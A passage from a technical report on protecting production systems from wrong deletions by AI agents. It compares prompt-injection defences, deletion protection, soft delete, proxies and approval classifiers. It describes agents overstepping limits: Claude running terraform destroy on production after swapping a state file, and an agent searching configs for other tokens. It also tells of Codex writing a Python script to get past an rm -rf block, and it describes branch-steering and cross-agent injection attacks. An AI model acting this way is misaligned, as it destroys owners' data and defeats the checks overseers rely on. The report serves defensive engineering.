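### Harmful steps already in the plan

The privileged model might have written the end of the program differently:

```
if quarantined_model("Have all rows left the orders table?", logs):
    drop_table("orders")
```

Now the table's name comes from the trusted plan, and the logs supply only a yes or no. An attacker can't add a step but can still mislead the agent into taking a harmful one that the plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on an agent that operates a web browser. A fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to the attacker's site.

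One adaptation of CaMeL needs plans with about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in a common benchmark of office tasks, because each plan has to cover what might appear on the screen. It retained at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

An interpreter can block branch steering by tagging everything inside the branch as untrusted too. Text in a log could then never cause the shop's agent to drop a table. If the shop applied the same policy to restarts, a crash report in a log couldn't cause the agent to restart a service either.

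Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the program into a state machine and tests rules on every possible path through it. One of their examples requires approval before an agent cuts an infected computer off from the network. The shop could write a similar rule,

AG(drop_table ⇒ approved),

which means that on every path, at every point, a call to `drop_table` requires an earlier approval. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns the offending path and the model revises the plan. The shop would find the problem before the first step instead of halfway through a repair. The checker has to approximate loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

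The separation can also fail between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The shop would have the same problem if one session wrote its recommendation into another session's request.

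### The cost in completed tasks

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 office tasks in areas such as email and banking, with attacks planted in the data that the tools return. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on it and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. *Trident* (2026) also found no successful attack. In its tests, CaMeL completed 42% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83% and 87% for the same models without a defence. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so in that test CaMeL reduced task completion by about 40 percentage points and prevented no attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction in CaMeL's original tests comparatively modest, but the reruns don't support that description.

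*SPA* (2026) measures separately how planning first and checking the data affect task completion. With a plan but no checks on where data came from, four of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53% of its tasks. Adding the checks stopped all four attacks but reduced completion to 29%, mostly because plans passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted data.

Investigating a full disk requires an agent to change its plan based on what it reads, but most AgentDojo tasks don't. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which have plans that depend partly on untrusted content. CaMeL completed 7% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 9% with Sonnet 4.5. Across all 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, including those under attack, it completed the task in 116. In 574 runs, its policy denied a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data.

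### Letting untrusted text decide within limits

Trident, the system the paper proposes, gives the planner some information from untrusted text. The planner sends a quarantined model questions that each have a fixed set of possible answers, and the model reads the text and picks an answer. A monitor counts each answer against a budget measured in bits. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among k categories uses log₂ k bits. For example, the shop's planner could send a question about whether orders, logs or temporary files are filling the disk, and the answer would use about 1.6 bits.

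If the budget is β bits for answers and σ bits for feedback on whether calls succeeded, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

courses of action, with the model's randomness and the user's decisions held fixed. The proof is machine-checked in the proof language Lean. At five bits in total this means at most 32 courses of action. But the median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, which allows about 17 million. The budgets never took effect in the main tests, so the protection there came from hiding the text, from policies and from the user's review. One bit is also enough to select a deletion if the policies permit it.

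Trident completed 54% to 74% of the ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model. At most 4.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved every request, and none succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. Trident completed only 22% to 41% under attack of the 18 tasks in which the content determines which actions to take, as the logs do at the shop.

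A run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, so 500 sessions a day would cost the shop $50 to $120. Trident also sent about one approval request per run under attack. If the shop's sessions were similar, its staff would have to answer roughly 500 requests a day.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues propose a standard for judging which parts of the problem a defence covers. They compare an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the program it produces does what the source code prescribes. An agent has intent-to-execution integrity if it meets four conditions:

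- Instruction integrity: every action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- Data flow integrity: data reaches only the arguments and destinations that its origin allows.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant additions to the data don't change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what it declares.

They argue that these conditions are sufficient by going through the agent's work step by step. At any moment the agent is making a decision, constructing a tool call or running a tool. An attacker can corrupt the decision, choose the wrong call, put the wrong data into it, or supply a tool with hidden behaviour. Each condition rules out one of these attacks.

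Qu and colleagues conclude that CaMeL fully enforces the first two conditions but neither of the others, while sandboxes partly enforce tool integrity. None of the 11 defences they examined fully covers all four conditions, though three partly cover each one. They based these ratings on the designs and ran no experiments. They consider judgment the hardest condition to enforce because the decision has to be based on the untrusted data, so the data can't be kept out of it. In the shop's example, the quarantined model's judgment is still wrong, but CaMeL saves the order table by not acting on it.

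The standard is also limited to attacks. The staging system's outdated message is part of the data from the start, and nobody added it to mislead the agent. An agent that acted on the message and dropped `orders` could still meet all four conditions.

### Checks in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to delete a file or connect to a network. Kashyap and colleagues place their defence there, so its checks apply whichever local tool or script the agent uses. The system, called Argus, works roughly like this:

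1. Argus records what the user typed. Text from files and web pages arrives through other channels, so it can't pass as the user's request.
2. A language model lists the files and addresses named in the request, with the rights it asks for on each. Argus grants the right to delete a named file only if the user's own words ask to remove, move or replace it.
3. Ordinary reads and writes inside the project folder go ahead. Argus holds riskier operations until it has authorised them, including network transmissions and the deletion of files that existed before the session.
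4. If neither the request nor the operator's settings cover an operation, another model judges whether the task needs it. Argus allows the operation only if that model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7.
5. Otherwise Argus kills the process responsible. The agent sees that the command failed and can try another way, but after ten such interventions the session ends.

If a user asks for a summary of a report and the agent tries to delete the file, Argus holds the deletion. It identifies files by the kernel's numbers instead of their paths, so links don't cause it to misidentify them. Argus runs only on Linux, but there it would have held a script like the one that followed folder links and deleted 48,218 live files. The auditing model would then have had to identify the mistake.

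Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones with real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. Argus reduced the attack success rate from 97.3% to 38.9% with GPT-5.1 and from 8.1% to zero with Claude Opus 4.7. Across four models, the task completion rate fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. With one of them, GLM-5.2, Argus raised false alarms in 28% of the harmless runs.

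None of the nine groups of attacks has deletion as its main goal. Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands and worst against those that used ordinary file reads and web requests. Deleting old files is unusual in most tasks, so Argus may do better against deletion attacks than these averages suggest, but someone would have to test that.

These results with the GPT models show how much protection and cost depend on the test:

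| Design and test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Completed tasks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 34.1% → 0% | 82.5% → 42.3% |
| CaMeL, ReplanInject | 68.1% → 0% | about 86% → 7.4% |
| Trident, ReplanInject, all requests approved | 68.1% → 4.1% | about 86% → 60.7% |
| CaMeL, Argus's test | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |
| Argus, its own test | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% |

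*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns against directly comparing defences that act at different layers. The results for CaMeL support this. It let no attacks through in two tests, but in the other it let through 45%, or about 57 of 126 scenarios. Only 15 of the 126 put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts, so these can't explain most of the successful attacks. The agent in that test worked through a shell, where one tool accepts any command, which may leave policies written for specific tools with little to check.

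Argus would add little protection for the shop's database. It checks network traffic by destination, and the agent needs to reach the database to do its work, so Argus would allow `DROP TABLE orders` as data sent to a permitted address.

### The designs at the invented shop

Suppose the shop had not restricted its agent's credentials, and the agent could still drop tables. The designs would then protect the order table as follows:

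| Design | A customer plants the false sentence | Staging logs the outdated message | A staff ticket wrongly orders the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Rule of Two, logs filtered by author | Protected if the filter checks each field | Not protected | Not protected |
| CaMeL, table names only from the request, branches tagged | Protected | Protected if the shop's own logs count as untrusted | Not protected |
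| Argus | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

In the last column, an employee has read the false log line and told the agent in a ticket to drop `orders`. CaMeL's planner puts the command into the program, and the table's name comes from a trusted source. The Rule of Two permits the session because all its input comes from staff. If the ticket asked for a file to be deleted instead, Argus would find the word "delete" in it and grant permission to delete.

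Kashyap and colleagues tested something similar with 15 scenarios in which the user's task contained the malicious instruction. With GPT-5.1, 14 of the 15 attacks succeeded despite Argus. None succeeded with the other three models, but two of those refused all 15 even without Argus.

A limit that applies regardless of what the request contains can still help. Anthropic says the defences that would have worked in the phishing exercise, where an employee pasted an attacker's prompt, were a block on the outgoing connection and a boundary that kept the credentials file out of reach. Trident also includes a policy that the administrator sets and that neither the agent nor the user can change. The shop's restricted database role is another such limit.

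With that role in place, CaMeL's approach is most useful for the 15 daily sessions that correct orders, because a compromised agent could still change 45,000 orders in one of them. The shop could require the order number to come from the staff ticket but let the new delivery address come from the customer's email. Text in the email could then no longer make the agent change anyone else's order. An engineer can test the policy by calling the function with an order number tagged as coming from an email. The interpreter should deny the call.

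If CaMeL failed at about half of these tasks, as it did on AgentDojo, engineers would have to make seven or eight more corrections each day, which would take about 75 minutes. It may fail less often here, because the corrections are alike and the shop could reuse one reviewed program for all of them. If an employee types the wrong order number into the ticket, the agent will still change the wrong order, and every check will pass.

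## Limiting the delete operation itself

An agent with the right credential and a trusted request can still delete the wrong thing. The damage then depends on how the delete operation works. Engineers can make a system refuse some deletions, slow others, and keep deleted data long enough for someone to restore it.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The DataTalks.Club community runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's entire live infrastructure, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code with HashiCorp's Terraform. A Terraform user describes servers, networks and databases in configuration files, and Terraform creates, changes or destroys the real ones to match. It records the resources it manages in a state file.

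The deletion came about like this:

1. Grigorev wanted to move another project's website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but some duplicates already existed.
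3. He told Claude to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line program and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which destroys everything in the state file, because this was simpler than deleting the duplicates through AWS. Grigorev found that logical and didn't stop it.

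The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had been running Claude in a mode that skips permission checks and had told it not to touch production.

`terraform destroy` deletes only what Terraform has on record, so it could not have reached production while the old state file was missing. Once the correct file was back, the command could delete production. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not how the command could reach production.

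Grigorev expected to restore the database from AWS's nightly 2 am backup. The event log showed that AWS had made the backup, but it had disappeared along with all the other automated snapshots. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill and got an answer in 40 minutes. AWS's staff found a snapshot he couldn't see from his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

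AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page states that automated backups deleted along with a database instance cannot be recovered. However, AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells customers to contact support at once, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

Grigorev then turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, made backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and moved the state file to online storage so that every computer uses the same one. He no longer lets Claude run commands. He reviews each Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself.

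### Deletion protection

Most cloud databases have a deletion-protection flag. While it is on, the provider refuses to delete the database, even for someone with permission to do so. With the flag on, `terraform destroy` would probably still have taken down the DataTalks.Club servers, but AWS would have kept the database.

The deletion protection flag is often off. RDS, AWS's database service, turns it on by default for databases created in the web console. Terraform leaves it off on RDS, according to a copy of the documentation at OpenFabr. By default, Terraform also deletes an RDS database's automated backups when it deletes the database. GitLab engineers wanted to change that setting in *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. On Google's database service, the flag is off unless the database is created in the console or with Terraform, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent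 deletion of an instance*. An agent that creates a database from the command line should therefore set the flag explicitly on either service.

On RDS, anyone who can modify the database's settings can switch the flag off without an outage by making one call, `modify-db-instance`. The same call enlarges the disk, which the invented shop wants its agent to do. If the shop used RDS, giving the agent permission to make that call would also let it switch off the flag. AWS lets customers restrict the call to databases with a certain tag, such as "development", but the shop needs the larger disk in production. It could instead give the permission to a small program that only enlarges disks, and let the agent call that program.

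Azure, Microsoft's cloud, separates the two permissions more cleanly. A customer can put a lock on a resource, and of Azure's built-in roles, only Owner and User Access Administrator can remove it, according to Ansible's *azure.azcollection.azure_rm_lock module*. An agent with a lesser role may have permission to delete resources but not to remove their locks.

Terraform has its own rule, `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy a resource with that rule (HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*). At DataTalks.Club, the rule would have blocked the whole `destroy` command, so the servers would have survived too. But removing the database's entry from the configuration also removes the rule, and Terraform then destroys the database on the next run. An agent tidying up configuration files could do this by accident. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*,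 one user concludes that only a policy in an external system can reliably prevent the destruction.

None of these flags protects the data inside a database. `DROP TABLE orders` deletes a table but leaves the database server in place, so the flags don't apply. Microsoft documents a similar limit in Azure, where a lock on a storage account restricts requests to manage the account but not operations directly on its data.

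To check that the agent can't switch off deletion protection, an engineer can try to do so with the agent's credential on an empty test database that has the same tags and permissions as the real one. The call should fail. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024) provides an alert when someone does switch it off, since a deletion may follow.

### Confirmations that the agent can give itself

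In AWS's web console, a person has to type "delete me" before RDS deletes a database. The command-line version doesn't require the phrase, and an agent could type it even if it did. Terraform normally waits for the user to type "yes" before it destroys anything, but the `-auto-approve` option skips this step. According to Grigorev's timeline, the DataTalks.Club deletion resulted from a command run with automatic approval.

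Error messages make this worse because a warning that blocks a command in an automated run often includes the option that overrides it, such as `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to get the command to succeed will add that option. The invented shop's agent learned about `CASCADE` from a PostgreSQL error message. Prisma, which makes the database toolkit from the July accident, cites a case in which a request about one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production.

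Let p be the chance that a session requests a wrong deletion, and q the chance that it confirms the request after a warning. The deletion goes ahead with probability

p × q.

If the confirmation came from a person who caught nine mistakes out of ten, q would be 0.1. But the agent confirms from the same context that led to the request, so q is close to 1. With q at 0.95, the shop's expected errors would fall from 1.8 to 1.7 a year. A warning can prevent more errors if it includes a fact that contradicts the context, for example that the table received an order one second ago.

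### Dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. In Terraform this is `terraform plan`, and a plan for the `destroy` command would have listed the course database. Grigorev saw the command and agreed with it, so reviewing the command alone was not enough. He might have stopped if he had seen the list, as he had an hour earlier when Terraform started to create too many resources.

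A plan made before Claude unpacked the archive would have listed only duplicates, and Grigorev could reasonably have approved it. The same command destroyed production a few minutes later. Terraform can save a plan to a file and carry out exactly that plan later, and it rejects the plan if the state has changed since. An approval should therefore apply to the saved plan rather than to the command.

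For `DROP TABLE orders CASCADE`, the shop could have a program outside the model produce a report like this:

- Rows: 40 million.
- Last write: less than a second ago.
- Also removed: the links from other tables to `orders`.
- Newest backup: 12 hours old, so 72,000 orders have no copy.

The program should take these facts from the database, because the agent's summary could repeat the false log line. The program could also enforce a rule automatically, such as refusing to drop a table written to in the past 30 days. An order arrives every 0.6 seconds, so this rule would have saved `orders` whether a customer or the staging system had written the false line. It would not protect a table of old tax records, which nobody has written to for years.

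PostgreSQL can run a deletion inside a transaction, count the affected rows and then roll the deletion back. Trying this with `DROP TABLE` on the live database would lock the table and block checkout, so the engineers should do it on a copy.

### Soft delete and delayed deletion

Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway's 48-hour soft delete for volumes applied only to deletions made in its web dashboard. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a database volume through the API. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and pointed to a warning in the documentation.

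Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours as well. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays deleting the backups, which had seemed to vanish with the PocketOS volume. Delaying deletion is a better fix than a warning because it protects customers who have never read the documentation and those whose agents ignore it.

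Still, 48 hours is short. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed. The recovery period has to be longer than people take to notice the loss, which means more than a month for a table that staff open once a month.

A soft delete also fails if the agent can end the recovery period early. Roboflow, which makes image-recognition software, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the folder at any time, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. AWS customers can choose to keep automated backups after deleting a database, but a single command deletes those too, as AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups* explains. An agent trying to free disk space might well look for such a command, because a soft delete frees no space until the recovery period ends.

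With delayed deletion, the data stays in use until a set date and then disappears. A mistaken deletion causes no immediate outage, but this also removes the clearest sign of the mistake. If the shop's agent scheduled `orders` for deletion in a week, checkout would work normally for seven days and then fail, with the data gone. With a soft delete, checkout fails within seconds, and an engineer can restore the table the same hour. Soft delete is therefore safer for a table in constant use, despite the short outage.

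PostgreSQL has no command that brings back a dropped table, so the shop would have to build its own soft delete. It could give the agent a function that moves a table into a `trash` schema, where the agent has no permissions, and have a nightly job drop tables that have been there for 30 days. Moving the table back takes seconds even at 2 terabytes, because PostgreSQL only changes an entry in its catalogue.

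Single rows are harder to protect. Many applications mark a row as deleted and leave it in the table, but every later query then has to exclude the marked rows. If a developer forgets this once, the shop might ship cancelled orders. Willison's *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It* relays programmer Brandur Leach's suggestion to move deleted records into a separate table instead. The shop would have to deny the agent access to that table and purge it on a schedule so that it doesn't keep customers' data forever.

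An engineer can check either version by deleting a small test table with the agent's credential, trying to purge it with the same credential, and then restoring it. The purge should fail, and the restored table should contain every row.

### Caps on rows and resources

Suppose the shop lets its agent delete abandoned orders, with a cap of 1,000 rows a minute and an automatic stop after ten minutes at the cap. A compromised session can then delete at most

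1,000 × 10 = 10,000 rows,

or 0.025% of the 40 million. Without the stop, deleting the whole table would take almost 28 days.

Losing the 10,000 rows may be more serious than it looks as a percentage. If they are the newest ones, the shop loses the last 100 minutes of orders, and it has probably shipped none of them. A session that deletes 999 rows a minute also never triggers the stop and could delete 1.4 million rows in a day. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit, which it can base on normal use. If the agent usually deletes 300 abandoned orders a day, a limit of 1,000 leaves enough room.

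The database or a proxy has to count deleted rows across all sessions together. If each session has its own limit, 20 sessions that read the same false log line can delete 20 times as much. In PostgreSQL, a trigger (a small program that runs when a table changes) can count the rows that a `DELETE` has removed and raise an error if there are more than 1,000. The error cancels the entire command, so an attempt to delete all 40 million rows at once removes none.

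`DROP TABLE` bypasses this cap because it doesn't delete rows one by one, so the trigger never runs and all 40 million rows disappear. `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table, also bypasses a trigger on `DELETE`. So does dropping a column, which removes one value from every row. Each of these commands needs its own rule. For `DROP TABLE`, a PostgreSQL superuser can install an event trigger, which applies to the whole database and can cancel the command. An agent that owns the table could disable the row trigger but not the event trigger.

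A cap on the number of resources has the same weakness. PocketOS lost everything with the deletion of one volume, which a limit of one deletion per hour would have allowed. To test the caps, an engineer can use a copy of the database and try to delete 1,001 rows, then 600 rows in each of two sessions within the same minute, and then run `TRUNCATE` and `DROP TABLE`. Only the first 600-row deletion should succeed.

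### Safe proxies

A proxy can apply such rules to many systems from one place. The agent sends its command to the proxy, which decides whether to pass it on. Google built proxies like this for its own engineers, years before anyone worried about language models in production. In a book chapter on what it calls safe proxies, Google describes one for command-line tools, some of which can shut down servers. When an engineer asks to stop a job in production, the proxy:

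1. logs the request,
2. checks whether the engineer belongs to a group that may use this tool,
3. waits for a second person to approve the command if the policy marks it as sensitive,
4. runs the command and returns its output.

The servers accept administrative commands only from the proxy, except through an emergency procedure. Without this restriction, an agent could bypass the proxy and send its command directly, as the PocketOS agent did with `curl`. Google's proxy also acts on behalf of the engineer who sent the request and has no high privileges of its own, so it avoids the flaw in Tymshare's compiler.

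Safe proxies are part of Google's Zero Touch Prod project, which requires every production change to go through automation, a software check or an audited emergency route. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. That figure covers outages of every kind, so the share of wrong deletions that a proxy would catch could be much higher or lower.

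Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) adds that the policies can depend on a command's arguments and how often it is run. A policy can allow listing resource use without approval but require a second person to approve deleting files. When a team needs only a few known operations, Google prefers a narrow interface with a method for each. The shop's two functions for correcting orders are such an interface.

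Google acknowledges that a proxy needs maintenance, that it can fail and block everyone, that its policy can contain errors, and that an attacker who takes it over gains a central position. Engineers also resent it when they are in a hurry. Google's example policy includes a test, which pairs a sample command with the expected decision. The shop could keep a list of such tests, including `DROP TABLE orders` with the expected decision "deny", and run them after every policy change.

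### What a policy engine should check

A policy that blocks dangerous commands by name is easy to get around. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which a user blocked `rm -rf`, a command that deletes folders. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hit the block and wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead. A policy that allows only listed commands is safer, but the entries have to be precise. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that a database command beginning with `SELECT` isn't necessarily read-only, since it can call a stored function that changes data.

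Rules for web requests need the same precision. Railway's API, for example, receives domain changes and `volumeDelete` at the same address, so a rule that checks only the address can't allow one and block the other. Willison describes httpjail, an experimental tool that puts a coding agent behind a proxy with rules for its web requests. According to ZenML's *Securing AI Agents with Network-Level Proxy Controls for Production Infrastructure*, the hosting company Deno gives agents write access to production systems to respond to outages, and controls the agents with a network proxy.

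Some policy engines calculate a score instead of following a list. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), a gate called GuardedAct rates each proposed action a with

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) × (1 − r(a)).

B(a) is the action's estimated blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered in the same incident, and r(a) measures how easily someone can reverse this type of action, from 0 to 1. By default, the gate runs an action automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends it to a human. A configuration rollback has an r of 0.90, so it passes even with the largest blast radius. A restart has an r of 0.10, so it passes only if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest.

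The published values of r don't include a deletion, and the formula can give one a passing score. Suppose the shop's agent considers moving all traffic to another data centre, with a blast radius of 100, and dropping a table, with a blast radius of 40. Dropping the table has an r of 0, so its score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, and the gate lets it through. It passes only because the agent also considered an action with a larger blast radius. A separate rule that no irreversible action may run on its score alone would fix this.

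### Undo in STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which agents repair faults in cloud services without human help. The system requires a way to undo every action, so it rejects irreversible destructive actions or converts them into reversible ones. If an agent tries to delete a file, for example, its tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

The agents measure the condition of the service as

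μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × failed machines,

where the weights w are positive and a higher μ is worse. A repair then goes through these stages:

1. The system records the current state. No other agent may change anything until the repair ends.
2. The repair agent runs at most 20 commands, with a dry run first where the platform offers one. The system puts each change on a stack.
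3. If μ is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If μ is higher or the service has crashed, an undo agent goes through the stack from the top and reverses each change.

In one of the paper's examples, μ is 15 when the agent installs a faulty version of a program. It rises to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent reverses the changes and μ returns to 15. If every undo restores the recorded state exactly, it follows by induction over the repairs that no repair leaves the service in a worse state than when the fault appeared.

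Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated faults with GPT-4o, now an old model. STRATUS repaired nine when it could undo and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the service in a state that later attempts could rarely fix. Because the test was small and measured repairs, it is weaker evidence that undo saves data than that it makes an agent more useful.

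The measure μ doesn't include lost data. If the shop's agent dropped a table of last year's invoices, the disk alert would clear, no new alert would appear, and μ would fall, so STRATUS would count the repair as a success. The safeguard for the invoices is the rule against actions without an undo, but Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

Undo can also destroy data. STRATUS locks out its other agents during a repair, but the shop can't lock out its customers. If a repair takes 20 minutes and the undo restores the whole order table from a snapshot, the 2,000 orders placed in that time disappear. Waghmare and Sufi saw this in tests with files and small databases. Restoring a snapshot brought back the starting state but erased what someone else had written since, while merging the versions preserved later changes as long as they didn't overlap with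 the agent's. The shop should therefore reverse only the agent's changes, row by row.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent.

### Actions that have no undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The last condition means that anything that leaves the company can't be undone. They drafted ratings for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. The ratings are rough, since one of the two researchers later reviewed 148 of them with AI help and agreed with only 75.

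Some actions without an undo still have a remedy. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls these compensatable and gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification. At the invented shop, the distinction looks like this:

| Action by the agent | Undo or remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change a delivery address | Write the old address back | Nothing, if the parcel hasn't left |
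| Move `orders` to `trash` | Move it back | 100 missed orders for each minute of outage |
| Refund the wrong customer | Ask for the money back | The loss, if the customer refuses |
| Email a customer's address to a stranger | None | The stranger knows the address |
| Purge a table from `trash` | None, unless a backup exists | Every row since the last backup is gone |

An action can become harder to undo, and so move down this table, while the agent is working. For example, a shop can easily correct a wrong delivery address at noon, but once the courier collects the parcels at two, the shop can only phone the courier. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design for agents that save the old state before every destructive step. Saving the old state doesn't help with sent emails and calls to outside services, so the design requires a human to approve them first.

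## Approving, detecting and stopping deletions

A purged table or a sent email can't be undone, so any check has to come before the action. A database can enforce checks that only require counting, such as a cap on deleted rows. Deciding whether a shop still needs a table of old tax records takes judgement from a person or a second model.

### Approval by the user

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%.

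Neither figure is an error rate, because the share of prompts approved doesn't measure how often users allow harmful commands or refuse harmless ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect approver would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users who approved only 93% would refuse at least 69 harmless commands for each dangerous one, so they would look too strict.

Other habits point more clearly to fatigue. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, so they evidently read those, although many of the rejections must be about design rather than safety. Almost half of the active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off.

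Anthropic also measured the errors directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't risking their own data, so the owner of a database would probably do better. Even so, Alexey Grigorev read `terraform destroy` and let it run with two and a half years of course records at stake.

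Suppose the invented shop's agent runs 40 commands per session, for a total of 20,000 a day. An engineer who spent five seconds on each would need about 28 hours to approve one day's commands, and would reach the fiftieth prompt after about four minutes. If tired approvers caught 5% of wrong deletions, they would prevent about one every 11 years.

Asking for approval less often helps. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can run most commands inside it without asking. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting requires someone to notice when the work goes off course, and many of the shop's sessions start from an alert while nobody is watching.

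The shop can measure its own approvers the way Anthropic did. A program outside the agent occasionally adds a fake request to the queue, such as one to drop a table that is plainly in use, and discards it whether or not the engineer approves it. Even if the engineers refuse all 20 fakes in three months, their miss rate could still be as high as about 15% by the 3/n rule.

### How auto mode decides

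Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a second model, called a classifier. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. Reading and searching files need no check. Neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control.
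2. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
3. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step. It compares the action with more than 20 rules, for example against mass deletion of cloud storage, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised.
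5. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

The classifier evaluates what a command would do, so an agent can't get a deletion approved by putting it in a script first. It also interprets authorisation narrowly. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the local branches. It is also designed to block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching configuration files for other tokens, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

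At the shop, the classifier would receive the ticket about the full disk and the command `DROP TABLE orders`, but not the false log line about the migration, so that line couldn't affect its decision. The command should fail the check because nobody has asked the agent to drop a table. If a staff ticket wrongly ordered the drop, the classifier would treat the command as authorised. An operator can prepare for this with a hard-deny rule, which blocks an action even when a user requests it.

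Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work. The shop could likewise give the classifier the dry-run report on a table.

### What auto mode would change at the shop

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also tested 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier caught about 83% and let about nine through. With the shop's 500 sessions of 40 commands, this gives

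500 × 40 × 0.4% = 80 false blocks a day,

1.8 × 17% ≈ 0.3 expected errors a year.

The chance of at least one error in a year would fall from 84% to 27%, if the catch rate carries over.

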